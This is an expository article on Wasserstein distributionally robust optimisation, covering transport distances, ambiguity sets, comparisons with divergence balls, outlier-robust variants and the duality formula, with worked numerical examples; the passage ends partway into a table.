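# Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation: how the worst case is computed, when it equals regularisation, and what it costs when each sample is an unordered collection

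## Background: worst-case decisions and the cost of moving probability

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation is a way to fit a model or make a decision when the data imperfectly represent future cases. For each candidate model, it finds the probability distribution within a fixed distance of the data under which the model does worst, then picks the model whose worst result is best. The distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the wider field to statistics, operations research and control theory, and describe its links to machine learning as a more recent discovery.

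### Two ways an average misleads

Much of statistical learning starts from an average. Take N samples x_1, …, x_N and a loss ℓ(θ, x), a number for how badly the model θ does on the sample x. Empirical risk minimisation chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the observed data:

min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ, x_i)

This average is the expected loss under the nominal distribution, which gives each observed sample weight 1/N. Suppose a shop has records of four deliveries, which came 0, 0, 1 and 3 days late. The nominal distribution puts weight 1/2 on a delay of 0 days, 1/4 on 1 day and 1/4 on 3 days. If every day of delay costs the shop 1, the average loss is 1 per delivery. An insurer offers to cover all delays for a flat 1.4 per delivery. Here θ stands for the shop's decision instead of a model, and under empirical risk minimisation the shop declines the offer because 1 is less than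 1.4.

Four deliveries are not many, and a choice that rests on a small sample tends to look better than it is. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a tutorial, derive this in a few lines. For a model fixed in advance, the average loss on the data is too high in some samples and too low in others, and correct on average. The minimum over many models is a different matter, because it can settle on whichever model the particular sample happened to suit. So, over repeated samples,

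E[ min over θ of the average loss ] ≤ min over θ of the true expected loss

A toy example shows the size of the effect. Suppose two models each have a loss of 0 or 2 with equal probability on any one sample, independently of each other, so both have a true expected loss of 1. Someone with a single sample picks the model with the lower loss. That lower loss is 0 three times in four, so it averages 0.5, although the chosen model's true expected loss is still 1. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and machine learning researchers call it overfitting.

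More data shrink that gap but do not help with a change in the source of the data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Set Representation Learning Under Inference-Time Element Corruption*, study models that are trained on clean, complete inputs and then used on damaged ones. For instance, each sample may be a point cloud, a collection of points, to which a faulty sensor has added stray points. The correct label is unchanged, but a few bad points can be enough to make the prediction wrong. Having the lowest average loss on clean data does not ensure that a model handles such inputs well.

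### The min-max problem

Overfitting and a change in the data have something in common: the loss that matters is an expected loss under a distribution other than the nominal one. Distributionally robust optimisation therefore works with an ambiguity set A, the set of distributions against which the decision must hold up, and solves

min over θ of max over Q in A of E_Q[ℓ(θ, x)]

where E_Q is the expected value when x follows the distribution Q. The part inside, finding the worst Q for a fixed θ, is the inner maximisation. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues reads the whole as a zero-sum game in which the decision-maker moves first and a fictitious opponent, "nature", answers with the most damaging distribution. If the true distribution belongs to A, the true expected loss cannot exceed the value of the inner maximisation. The decision-maker then has a figure that errs on the side of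 caution, where the plain average erred on the side of hope.

How cautious distributionally robust optimisation is depends on the size of A. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the two extremes. If A holds only the true distribution, the problem becomes ordinary stochastic optimisation, which minimises expected loss under a distribution assumed to be known. If A holds every distribution on the possible outcomes, the worst case puts all the probability on the single worst outcome, and the problem becomes classical robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities. For the shop, a set holding only the nominal distribution trusts the records completely. It gives an expected loss of 1 without insurance, so the shop declines. A set holding every distribution on delays of 0 to 3 days uses only the range of the records and gives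 a worst case of 3, so the shop insures.

Useful ambiguity sets lie between these extremes. In 1958 Herbert Scarf, whom both surveys credit with the first such model, asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. His ambiguity set contained all distributions with that mean and variance. The Wasserstein approach instead uses all distributions close to the nominal one, which requires a definition of "close".

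### The cheapest way to move probability

The ground cost c(x, x') is the cost of moving one unit of probability from sample x to sample x'. In the survey by Kuhn and colleagues, it only has to be nonnegative, equal zero when x = x', and satisfy a mild continuity condition. It may be infinite, which rules out the corresponding move.

A transport plan π is a joint distribution that says how much probability moves from each point of one distribution to each point of another. The amounts that leave x must add up to the weight that the starting distribution P has at x, and the amounts that arrive at x' must add up to the weight that the target Q has there. The plan costs Σ π(x, x') c(x, x'). To get the Wasserstein distance of order p, one sets the ground cost to the distance between samples raised to the power p, finds the cheapest plan, and takes the p-th root:

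W_p(P, Q) = ( min over plans π of Σ π(x, x') ‖x − x'‖^p )^(1/p)

For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. The root brings the result back to the units of the original distance, which are days in the shop's case. The 2019 tutorial dates the problem to Gaspard Monge in 1781 and its modern form to Leonid Kantorovich in 1942.

The delivery records are small enough to do by hand. Let P be the nominal distribution, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 on delays of 0, 1 and 3 days. Let Q be a worse season, with weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 on the same delays. One plan is:

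| From (P) \ to (Q) | 0 days | 1 day | 3 days | Weight in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 day | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 days | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Weight in Q | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

A quarter of the probability moves from 0 to 1, a distance of 1, and a quarter moves from 1 to 3, a distance of 2. The rest stays where it is. For order 1 the cost is 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 2 = 0.75. No plan can cost less, because moving an amount m of probability over a distance r changes the mean by at most m · r, and the mean delay has to rise by 0.75, from 1 day to 1.75. So W_1(P, Q) = 0.75. A valid plan can cost more. For example, spreading the probability from every starting point in the proportions of Q costs 1.5.

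The order p sets how heavily long moves count. Another plan leaves the probability at 1 day in place and moves 1/4 directly from 0 to 3. For order 1, it has the same cost as the plan in the table, 0.75. For order 2, it costs 1/4 · 9 = 2.25, while the table's plan costs 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 4 = 1.25. The table's plan is then the only one with the lowest cost, and W_2(P, Q) = √1.25, about 1.12. As p grows without limit, only the longest move counts, however little probability is moved that far, and the distance in the example approaches 2.

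Finding the best transport plan between two distributions on finitely many points is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The problem is harder when one distribution is continuous. The 2019 tutorial cites a proof that computing the distance between a uniform distribution on a cube and a distribution on just two points is #P-hard when the dimension is part of the input, so nobody expects an efficient exact method. The inner maximisation can often still be solved, even though any Wasserstein ball of positive size contains continuous distributions, because a duality argument avoids computing those distances.

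### The radius

The ambiguity set is the ball of radius ε around the nominal distribution P, which contains every distribution Q with W_p(Q, P) ≤ ε. When ε = 0, the ball contains only P, and the method reduces to empirical risk minimisation.

The radius limits how far nature can move probability away from the samples. With 100 samples, order 1 and ε = 0.1, nature can move every sample by 0.1, or one sample by 10, or a tenth of one sample's weight by 100. With order 2, the squared distances must average at most 0.01, so nature can still move every sample by 0.1 but can move a whole sample no further than 1. For the same radius, the ball of order 2 always fits inside the ball of order 1. At ε = 1, the bad season Q is inside the ball of order 1, where its distance is 0.75, but outside the ball of order 2, where its distance is 1.12.

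The shop can now choose a level of caution between the two extremes. Under order 1, no distribution in the ball has a mean delay above 1 + ε. At ε = 0.75, the worst expected loss without insurance is 1.75, which the season Q attains, so insurance at 1.4 is the better choice. The same is true for any ε above 0.4. If the shop is worried about overfitting, ε should match the likely error of the nominal distribution, which falls as records accumulate. If it is worried that the world will change, ε should match the size of the change, which may be hard to estimate from old records.

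### Two levels of comparison

Readers new to the subject often confuse the ground cost with the Wasserstein distance. The ground cost compares two samples, such as a delay of 1 day and a delay of 3 days, while the Wasserstein distance compares two distributions of samples, such as the recorded season and a bad one. The Wasserstein distance is undefined until someone chooses a ground cost.

Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000) make the dependence explicit in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*. To search a collection of pictures by colour, they treated each picture as a distribution of colours. They point out that comparing two pictures first requires a "ground distance" between single colours, which they took from experiments on human colour vision. The transport problem then uses that distance to compute a distance between whole pictures. They called the result the "earth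 mover's distance", and computer scientists still use the name.

The confusion arises because the same object can be a distribution in one problem and a single sample in another. In Rubner and colleagues' example, a picture is a distribution, so the transport distance compares pictures. In robust training of an image classifier, a picture is normally one sample. The ground cost compares pictures, often by a plain norm on the pixel values, and the transport distance compares whole datasets of them. When each sample is itself an unordered collection, the ground cost can also be a transport distance, which nests one transport problem inside the other.

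### Lipschitz functions, dual norms and regularisation

Moving probability matters only in so far as it changes the loss. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if its output changes by at most L times the change in its input:

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L ‖x − x'‖

A charge of 1 per day of delay has L = 1, and a charge of 5 per day has L = 5. A charge equal to the square of the delay has no such constant if delays can grow without limit, because the curve keeps getting steeper.

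For a Lipschitz loss, the transport plan gives a bound at once. A piece of probability that travels a distance r changes the expected loss by at most L · r times its weight. Adding up over the cheapest plan, the expected losses under P and Q differ by at most L · W_1(P, Q). Every distribution in a ball of radius ε, of any order p ≥ 1, therefore satisfies

expected loss under Q ≤ average loss on the data + ε L

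By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, W_1(P, Q) equals the largest gap between expected values under P and Q that any function with L = 1 can produce. In the delivery example, f(x) = x produces this largest gap, 0.75.

Many models score a sample by a weighted sum w · x of its d features. The Lipschitz constant of that score is the dual norm of the weights, the largest value that w · x takes when x has norm at most 1:

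‖w‖∗ = max of w · x over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1

Let w = (3, −4), and consider the largest value of w·x over vectors x of norm at most 1. If the ground cost uses the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute coordinate, then each coordinate of x can reach 1 or −1. The best choice is (1, −1), which gives 7, the ℓ1 norm of w (the sum of its absolute values). If the ground cost uses the ℓ1 norm, the best choice is (0, −1), which puts all of x on the weight that is larger in absolute value and gives 4, the ℓ∞ norm of w. The Euclidean norm ℓ2 is its own dual and gives 5. The norm that measures movement between samples therefore determines which norm to use for the weights.

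Regularisation adds a penalty to the average loss, such as a multiple of the norm of the weights, to discourage models that fit the sample too closely. For example, if one weight vector has average loss 0.10 and norm 5, and another has average loss 0.15 and norm 2, the first is preferred without a penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 times the norm, the totals are 0.35 and 0.25, so the second is preferred. For a linear classifier whose loss has slope at most 1, the bound above has the same form: it is the average loss plus ε‖w‖∗, a penalty with the radius ε as its multiplier. The 2019 tutorial gives conditions under which the bound is exact, one of which concerns labels and enters through the ground cost.

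### What counts as near

When samples carry labels, the ground cost has to price a change of label as well as a change of input. For a label y of +1 or −1, the tutorial in effect uses

c((x, y), (x', y')) = ‖x − x'‖ + κ if the labels differ, and ‖x − x'‖ if they agree

so that κ is the price of switching a label. Suppose a hospital has 100 different scans, with the labels "ill" and "healthy". In one altered dataset, a miscalibrated machine shifts every scan by 0.08 in the same direction and all labels stay. In another, the scans stay and five of the "ill" labels become "healthy". The distances of order 1 from the original data are:

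| Ground cost | Every scan shifts by 0.08 | Five labels switch |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| κ = 10 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| κ = ∞ | 0.08 | ∞ |
| 1 for any change at all | 1 | 0.05 |

With κ = 1, the mislabelled data are nearer than the shifted scans. With κ = 10, they are six times as far away as the scans, and a ball of radius 0.1 no longer contains them. With κ = ∞, no finite radius is large enough to include them. Kuhn and colleagues describe κ = ∞ as assuming uncertain inputs and certain outputs, and they obtain the exact norm penalty for linear classifiers under this assumption. It suits the damaged inputs that Chen and colleagues consider, where the label is still correct. But it also prevents probability from moving between labels, so every distribution in the ball has the same share of "ill" cases as the data, and the model gets no protection against a rise in the disease either.

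The last row of the table sets the ground cost to 1 for a change of any size. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues shows that this turns the transport distance into total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Shifting every scan slightly now moves the dataset a distance of 1, the greatest possible, while the five wrong labels move it only a little. Rubner and colleagues found the same all-or-nothing treatment in the usual methods for comparing colour histograms, which count two colours as identical if they fall in the same bin and as unrelated if they do not. Two nearly equal shades of blue on either side of a bin boundary then differ as much as blue and yellow.

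## Why transport distance was preferred to moments and divergences

Scarf's newsvendor model came almost fifty years before the first Wasserstein ball around data. In the meantime, researchers built ambiguity sets from means and variances, or from divergences, which measure how much the probabilities in one distribution differ from those in another. Transport distance was preferred largely because of which distributions these sets include and exclude.

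### Fixing the mean and variance

A newsvendor chooses how many newspapers to stock before knowing the demand. Suppose demand has mean 50 and standard deviation 5, each unsold paper costs 1 and each missed sale costs 99. Against the worst distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the best stock is about 75 papers. Under that distribution, demand takes only two values, 49.5 with probability 0.99 and 99.7 with probability 0.01. If demand is normally distributed instead, the best stock is about 62, which demand exceeds with probability 0.01.

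Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object that moment sets can lead to poor decisions, citing work by Wang and colleagues in which Scarf's approach produces a two-point worst case and a decision that does poorly under likelier demand. They also find it curious to assume exact knowledge of a few moments and ignorance of everything else, since a modeller with data knows more than two moments and one without data does not know even those.

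More data do not remove the two-point distribution from the set. A million records may make the estimated mean and variance almost exact, but the two-point distribution still matches both. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye allowed for error in the estimated moments in a 2010 paper, which Rahimian and Mehrotra credit with naming distributionally robust optimisation. This makes the moment assumption more realistic, but the set still depends on the data only through those moments.

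### Comparing probabilities bin by bin

Divergence balls use the whole set of observed frequencies. Divide the possible outcomes into bins, and let P_j and Q_j be the probabilities that the nominal distribution P and another distribution Q give to bin j. A φ-divergence is

D(Q, P) = Σ P_j φ(Q_j / P_j)

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The ambiguity set contains every Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r. Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ Q_j log(Q_j / P_j), also called relative entropy. Choosing φ(t) = −log t gives what Gao and Kleywegt call Burg entropy, Σ P_j log(P_j / Q_j), which is relative entropy with the two distributions exchanged. Such balls can serve as statistical confidence regions, and for several choices of φ the inner maximisation is easy.

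The formula compares Q with P inside each bin and never uses the distance between bins. The shop's delivery records show the consequence. They put weight 1/2 on a delay of 0 days and 1/4 each on 1 and 3 days. Suppose a quarter of all deliveries, previously on time, now arrive late:

| New delay of that quarter | Kullback–Leibler | Burg entropy | W_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
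| 2 days | ∞ | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 3 days | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 30 days | ∞ | 0.35 | 7.5 |

Both divergences rate a slip of 1 day and a slip of 3 days as equal, because the records contain both delays equally often. A slip of 2 days is infinitely far away in Kullback–Leibler divergence, because no recorded delivery was 2 days late. Every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around the data is a reweighting of the samples, so none gives any probability to an unseen point. Reweighting clean point clouds therefore cannot produce the damaged ones that Chen and colleagues study.

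Burg entropy does allow unseen outcomes, but it penalises 2 days and 30 days equally. It also excludes a continuous true distribution, for a different reason. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that when the nominal distribution comes first in the relative entropy, every distribution in the ball must put positive probability on each training sample. A distribution with a density puts zero probability on any single point, so it lies outside the ball whatever the radius. Sorting the data into bins avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the bins.

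Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the missing notion of distance with three images, each reduced to a histogram of grey levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The decision-maker holds a copy of a true image, made by a device that loses contrast. The device has lightened the black pixels and darkened the white ones, so the copy's histogram is the true one squeezed inwards. The third image is a pathological one, too dark to show much detail. The distances from the copy are:

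| Image | Kullback–Leibler | W_1 |
|---|---|---|
| True image | 5.05 | 30.7 |
| Dark image | 2.33 | 84.0 |

A Kullback–Leibler ball with a radius below 2.33 excludes both images. Between 2.33 and 5.05 it contains the dark image but not the true one. Above 5.05 it contains both, so it cannot protect against the true image without also protecting against the irrelevant dark one. A Wasserstein ball of order 1 can contain the true image alone, at any radius from 30.7 up to 84.0. The minimum radius is also easy to interpret, because 30.7 is the average shift in grey levels per pixel needed to restore the true histogram.

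Gao and Kleywegt constructed this example, and transport distance describes its fault well because every pixel's grey level shifts by a moderate amount. A sensor with a few dead pixels would instead turn scattered white pixels black. That moves a little probability almost the whole length of the grey scale, so transport distance could make a minor fault look serious.

### The first Wasserstein balls

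Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, credit Georg Pflug and David Wozabal with the first Wasserstein ambiguity set around data, which they applied to portfolio choice in 2007. According to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, researchers believed that Wasserstein problems were harder to solve than the ordinary stochastic problem with a known distribution, while moment problems were often proving easier.

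The difficulty arose because early methods searched for the worst case over both the positions and the weights of a distribution's points. A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, but it is enough to search its extreme points, the members that are not mixtures of other members. These are discrete distributions with a fixed number of points. The expected loss is the sum of each point's weight times the loss at its position. Because both are unknown, their product generally makes the problem non-convex, so a search that improves step by step can stop at a distribution with a higher expected loss than its neighbours but not the highest in the ball.

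Earlier methods wrote the Wasserstein problem as a difference of convex functions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that these methods took considerable effort and did not guarantee a global optimum. This is a serious defect in a robust method, because if the search misses the worst distribution, the reported worst-case loss is too low and the decision-maker no longer has an upper bound. Only special cases, such as losses that are linear in the uncertain quantity, avoided these difficulties. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn then showed that many Wasserstein problems have an exact convex reformulation.

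### What the worst newsvendor demand looks like

Once the Wasserstein worst case was computable, Gao and Kleywegt compared it with the worst case under a divergence. They returned to the newsvendor problem, with a cost of 1 for each unsold unit and 1 for each missed sale, and demand between 0 and 100. They drew samples of 50 and 500 records from two distributions. One was binomial with 100 trials and success probability 0.5, which is symmetric with a peak at 50, and the other was geometric with parameter 0.1, truncated at 100, which makes low demand the most likely. For each sample they built a Wasserstein ball and a Burg entropy ball, choosing each radius so that the ball would contain the true distribution with probability above 95%.

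With binomial data, the Wasserstein worst case has smooth tails and two modes, one at low demand and one at high demand. The Burg worst case is asymmetric and split into separate pieces, with a large spike at 100, especially for 50 records. With geometric data, the Wasserstein worst case has a peak at low demand and a heavy tail towards high demand, while the Burg worst case again has a spike at the boundary.

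If one unseen outcome is given probability m and all the other probabilities are multiplied by 1 − m, the Burg entropy is −log(1 − m), wherever the unseen outcome lies. The worst-case distribution can therefore put up to 1 − e^(−r) on any unseen outcome, so the spike appears at the most expensive one. The modeller chose the upper limit of 100. If it had been 200, the spike could have moved to 200 and cost the newsvendor far more, although the records would be the same.

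This test supports only a modest claim, because Gao and Kleywegt judge the worst cases by whether their shapes look realistic, report no costs for the resulting stock levels, and test only one divergence. The worst case's shape also depends on the order of the Wasserstein distance. Under order 1, moving demand away from the stock level adds 1 to the loss per unit of distance, whether many records move slightly or a few move far. Many distributions therefore tie for the worst, including some with a spike at 100. Order 2 uses squared distance, which favours small shifts of many records.

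In another of their examples, which bears more directly on decisions, a system earns 1 for every customer who arrives while it is on and costs money for as long as it runs. The data are recorded sequences of arrival times. Empirical risk minimisation switches the system on only at the exact recorded instants, which catches every recorded customer at no running cost but misses all future customers if they arrive even slightly earlier or later. A Kullback–Leibler ball does not help, because it only reweights the recorded sequences. A Wasserstein ball lets the arrival times shift, so the robust plan keeps the system on for whole intervals. In a simulation with ten recorded sequences, these intervals came close to the optimal ones under the true arrival rate.

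### The case for relative entropy

The ball that produced the spike also has a strong theoretical defence. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) considers N independent samples from a finite list of m possible outcomes. Without assuming an ambiguity set, it examines every continuous rule that turns the observed frequencies into an estimate of a decision's expected cost. Disappointment occurs when the true expected cost is higher than the estimate. With the plain average, this happens about half the time, however many samples there are. Van Parys and colleagues require the probability of disappointment to shrink at least as fast as e^(−rN), to first order in the exponent and for every possible true distribution. They then look for the rule that meets this requirement with the lowest estimates.

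There is exactly one best rule:

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ, x)], subject to Σ P_j log(P_j / Q_j) ≤ r

This is distributionally robust optimisation over a relative entropy ball, with the nominal distribution as the first argument. Gao and Kleywegt call this the Burg entropy ball. The worst-case form follows from the requirements, which do not mention a worst case.

The proof uses Sanov's theorem. If Q is the true distribution, the probability that N samples have frequencies close to P is roughly e^(−ND), where D is the relative entropy in the constraint. If another rule gives a lower estimate at some P, then there is a distribution Q with D below r under which the expected cost is above that estimate. When Q is the true distribution, the probability that the samples look like P shrinks more slowly than e^(−rN), so the other rule underestimates the expected cost too often.

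The same reasoning makes the spike easier to defend. If an outcome has probability m, then N samples all miss it with probability (1 − m)^N. This equals e^(−rN) exactly when m = 1 − e^(−r), the largest spike that the ball allows. For example, an outcome with probability 5.8% has a 5% chance of never appearing in 50 records. With 500 records, an outcome with probability 0.6% has the same chance of being missed. The records alone cannot rule out a demand of 100. Van Parys and colleagues criticise the more common Kullback–Leibler ball, which swaps the two arguments of the divergence, for ignoring outcomes that have not occurred in the data.

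The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they assume different knowledge. The optimality theorem requires protection under every distribution on the list and uses no information about which outcomes resemble each other. That suits categorical outcomes, such as which of five suppliers will fail. But a newsvendor whose recorded demands all lie between 35 and 65 knows that a demand of 66 is more plausible than one of 100, and a transport distance can express this.

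The theorem also assumes a finite list of outcomes and a large sample. Van Parys and colleagues give a bound for any sample size, which is that the probability of disappointment is at most (N + 1)^m e^(−rN). With three outcomes and r = 0.05, this bound is still above 1, and so uninformative, at 300 samples, but it falls to about 0.2% at 500. With the newsvendor's 101 demand levels and the same r, it drops below 1 only after about 20,000 samples. The theorem also requires the samples to come from the distribution that the decision will face, so it addresses overfitting but not a change in the source of the data.

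The relative entropy ball also gives a different safety margin from the Wasserstein ball. For small r, it adds to the average observed loss an amount proportional to √r times the standard deviation of the observed losses. Two models whose losses on the data have the same standard deviation therefore get the same margin, even if a slight change in the inputs would sharply increase one model's losses and leave the other's unchanged.

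### Where the geometric picture fails

Unlike a divergence radius, the radius of a Wasserstein ball has a meaning in the units of the data. That meaning comes entirely from the ground cost, as the hospital scans showed. When a sample has several features, the ground cost must also put them on a common scale. Suppose each delivery record holds a delay in days and a parcel weight. Switching from kilograms to grams makes every difference in weight a thousand times as large, so a ball of the same radius contains different distributions. Changing the units does not affect a divergence if each bin keeps the same contents.

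Gross errors in the data cause more trouble. Suppose a clerk at the shop enters the 3-day delivery as 300 days. The average recorded delay jumps from 1 day to 75.25. Correcting the error means moving a quarter of the probability by 297 days, so the true records are 74.25 away under order 1 and 148.5 away under order 2. The smallest ball of order 1 that includes them has a worst expected delay of 149.5 days, which is useless for deciding about insurance. In total variation the true records are only 1/4 away, because one record in four is wrong. Nietert and colleagues point to simple regression problems in which this kind of contamination makes the standard Wasserstein method arbitrarily worse than the best model.

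Their remedy combines the two notions of distance. Let δ be the fraction of the data that may be arbitrarily wrong. The outlier-robust distance is

W_p^δ(P, Q) = min of W_p(P', Q) over all P' within total variation δ of P

One may replace up to a fraction δ of the data before measuring the transport distance. Nietert and colleagues prove that this is the same as partial transport, in which a plan moves only 1 − δ of the probability and leaves the remaining δ of each distribution unmatched. With δ = 1/4, the shop's faulty records are at distance 0 from the true ones.

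They are also at distance 0 from records in which the same delivery took 30,000 days. Trimming alone therefore allows a quarter of the probability to be placed anywhere, and the worst case becomes infinite. To prevent this, Nietert and colleagues require the distributions to satisfy a moment condition, which brings back a version of Scarf's assumption. In the form they use for computation, the mean squared distance from a robust estimate of the centre must stay below a limit. For the shop, dropping the lowest and highest records and averaging the other two gives a centre of 0.5 days. If the limit is 4, the 300-day entry cannot be given its original weight, and with δ = 1/4 and ε = 0 the worst expected delay is about 1.35 days. The shop declines insurance at 1.4, as it would under the plain average of the correct records. However, the limit of 4 has to come from outside knowledge, and a looser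 one would reverse the decision.

Even the best possible method leaves some error. An earlier paper, *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2021), showed that estimation with the trimmed distance comes close to the smallest achievable error when the clean distributions have bounded moments of order q > p. That error is of order δ^(1/p − 1/q). For p = 1 and q = 2 this is √δ, so corrupting 1% of the data causes an error of about 0.1, not 0.01. This is because a clean distribution with variance 1 can have 1% of its probability about ten standard deviations from the mean. Removing that 1% as suspected corruption shifts the mean by about 0.1, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether it was corrupt.

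The guarantee for decisions has a similar form. If the best model's loss has Lipschitz constant L and the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, then the chosen model's expected loss exceeds the best by at most a constant times

L (ε + √(dδ))

The ε term accounts for small shifts and the √(dδ) term for outliers. Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate across all Lipschitz losses. When the best loss depends on only k linear combinations of the d features, k replaces d in the rate.

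Nietert and colleagues tested their outlier-robust method on linear regression with ten dimensions and 10 to 100 samples. They multiplied the features by 8 and the label by −64 in a tenth of the samples, and shifted every label by 0.1. The method stayed close to the best model whenever the share of corrupted samples it assumed was at least the true 10%. The experiment confirms the theory more than it measures typical gains, because they chose this corruption to make the standard method's excess loss grow without limit as the multipliers increase.

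Nietert and colleagues compare their solution to the outlier problem with other approaches. Runtian Zhai and colleagues refined the risk function used with divergence balls, and their method handles outliers but not small shifts of the inputs. Amine Bennouna and Bart Van Parys combined a divergence for sampling error with the Prokhorov distance for outliers, in a method that can be computed efficiently. Nan Jiang and Weijun Xie used the best case over a set of distributions instead of the worst, which lets the optimiser discount implausible records, but their problem is non-convex and scales poorly.

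Computing with the trimmed ball is a convex problem for the losses that Nietert and colleagues consider, but the modeller must know more than with a plain Wasserstein ball. Matching the guarantee requires knowing the size of the small shifts, and either the fraction of outliers or the spread of the clean data, each to within a constant factor. Upper bounds on all three also give a guarantee, but a weaker one that loosens as those bounds grow.

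## How duality turned the worst case into one search per sample

Until 2015, computing a Wasserstein worst case usually meant a non-convex search that could stop at the wrong distribution. By the spring of 2016, four pairs of researchers had proved versions of a formula that removes this search. Take N samples x_1, …, x_N, a fixed model with loss ℓ, and a Wasserstein ball of order p and radius ε around the data. The worst expected loss in the ball equals

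min over λ ≥ 0 of { λ ε^p + (1/N) Σ sup over x' of [ ℓ(x') − λ ‖x' − x_i‖^p ] }

Here "sup" means the least upper bound, which is the maximum when one exists. The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but the right-hand side involves only a single number λ and, for each sample, a search for one point x' that has a high loss and is not too far from the sample.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved this in 2015 for order 1 and for losses built from concave pieces. Zhao and Guan derived the formula independently in *Data-driven risk-averse stochastic optimization with Wasserstein metric* (2018), which first circulated in 2015. In 2016, Blanchet and Murthy, in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, and Gao and Kleywegt posted proofs of much more general versions within days of each other. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust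 Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) later gave a short proof that covers nearly all of these cases.

### From distributions to plans

The inner problem maximises the expected loss over distributions Q that satisfy W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε. Raising both sides of this constraint to the power p gives an equivalent one, in which the minimum transport cost of moving probability from P to Q is at most ε^p.

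Checking whether a given Q meets the condition would require finding the optimal transport plan from P to Q, which can be very hard when Q is continuous. The worst case can be found without solving that problem, because if any plan from P to Q stays within the budget, the optimal one does too, and Q is in the ball. One can therefore choose a plan directly and take Q to be the distribution it produces.

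With N samples, a plan is easy to describe. Each sample x_i has weight 1/N, and a distribution Q_i says where that weight goes. It may all go to one point, or to several, or spread out continuously. The problem becomes

max over Q_1, …, Q_N of (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[ℓ(x')]

subject to (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[‖x' − x_i‖^p] ≤ ε^p

Both lines are linear in the unknown distributions Q_i, so the problem is a linear program, though one with infinitely many variables. It does not contain the product of positions and weights that caused difficulty in the earlier methods.

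### A price on movement

Only the budget links the samples. Without it, each sample would move to the point with the highest loss. The next step is to replace the limit on movement with a penalty of λ ≥ 0 per unit of transport cost.

Any plan within the budget has a leftover, ε^p minus its cost, that is zero or positive. Adding λ times the leftover to the expected loss can therefore only raise it:

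expected loss ≤ (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[ℓ(x')] + λ ( ε^p − (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[‖x' − x_i‖^p] )

Collecting the terms that belong to each sample gives

expected loss ≤ λ ε^p + (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[ ℓ(x') − λ ‖x' − x_i‖^p ]

The expectation for sample i averages the bracket over all the destinations of that sample. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so

expected loss ≤ λ ε^p + (1/N) Σ sup over x' of [ ℓ(x') − λ ‖x' − x_i‖^p ]

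The single maximum over all plans has now split into N separate searches, one per sample. The inequality holds for every plan within the budget and every λ ≥ 0, a property called weak duality. A poor choice of λ therefore loosens the bound but does not invalidate it, provided each search finds the true supremum.

Strong duality is the further claim that the two sides are equal at the best λ. When the radius is positive, leaving every sample in place uses none of the budget, so the constraint has slack. In a linear problem of this kind, that slack and a finite worst case are enough to make the two sides equal. Zhao and Guan argue this way. They also give each sample a second multiplier, which ensures that exactly 1/N of the probability leaves it. At the optimum, this multiplier equals 1/N times the value of that sample's search. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn instead apply a known duality theorem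 for moment problems, since the constraint on the Q_i limits an expected value.

### Two data points worked through

Suppose the data are 1 and 3, the loss is x², the order is 2 and the radius is 0.5. The average loss is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the budget is 0.5² = 0.25.

For a sample x, the search maximises x'² − λ(x' − x)². If λ is 1 or less, this grows without limit as x' moves away, so such a λ gives an infinite and useless bound. If λ is above 1, the expression has a single peak. Setting the derivative 2x' − 2λ(x' − x) to zero gives

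x' = λx/(λ − 1), with the value λx²/(λ − 1)

Averaging that value over the two samples gives 5λ/(λ − 1), because the average of x² is 5. What remains is to minimise

0.25λ + 5λ/(λ − 1)

over λ > 1. The derivative is 0.25 − 5/(λ − 1)², which is zero when λ − 1 = √20. So λ is about 5.47. The samples move to about 1.22 and 3.67, and the worst expected loss is about 1.37 + 6.12 = 7.49. The exact value is (√5 + 0.5)².

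The sample at 1 moves by 0.2236 and the sample at 3 by 0.6708. The squared distances are 0.05 and 0.45, which average 0.25, so the plan uses the whole budget. The new losses are about 1.50 and 13.47, which average 7.49, the same as the bound. This distribution is therefore a worst case, because no distribution in the ball can have an average loss above the bound.

Other values of λ show how the price controls spending:

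| λ | Points found by the search | Mean squared move | Bound on the worst case |
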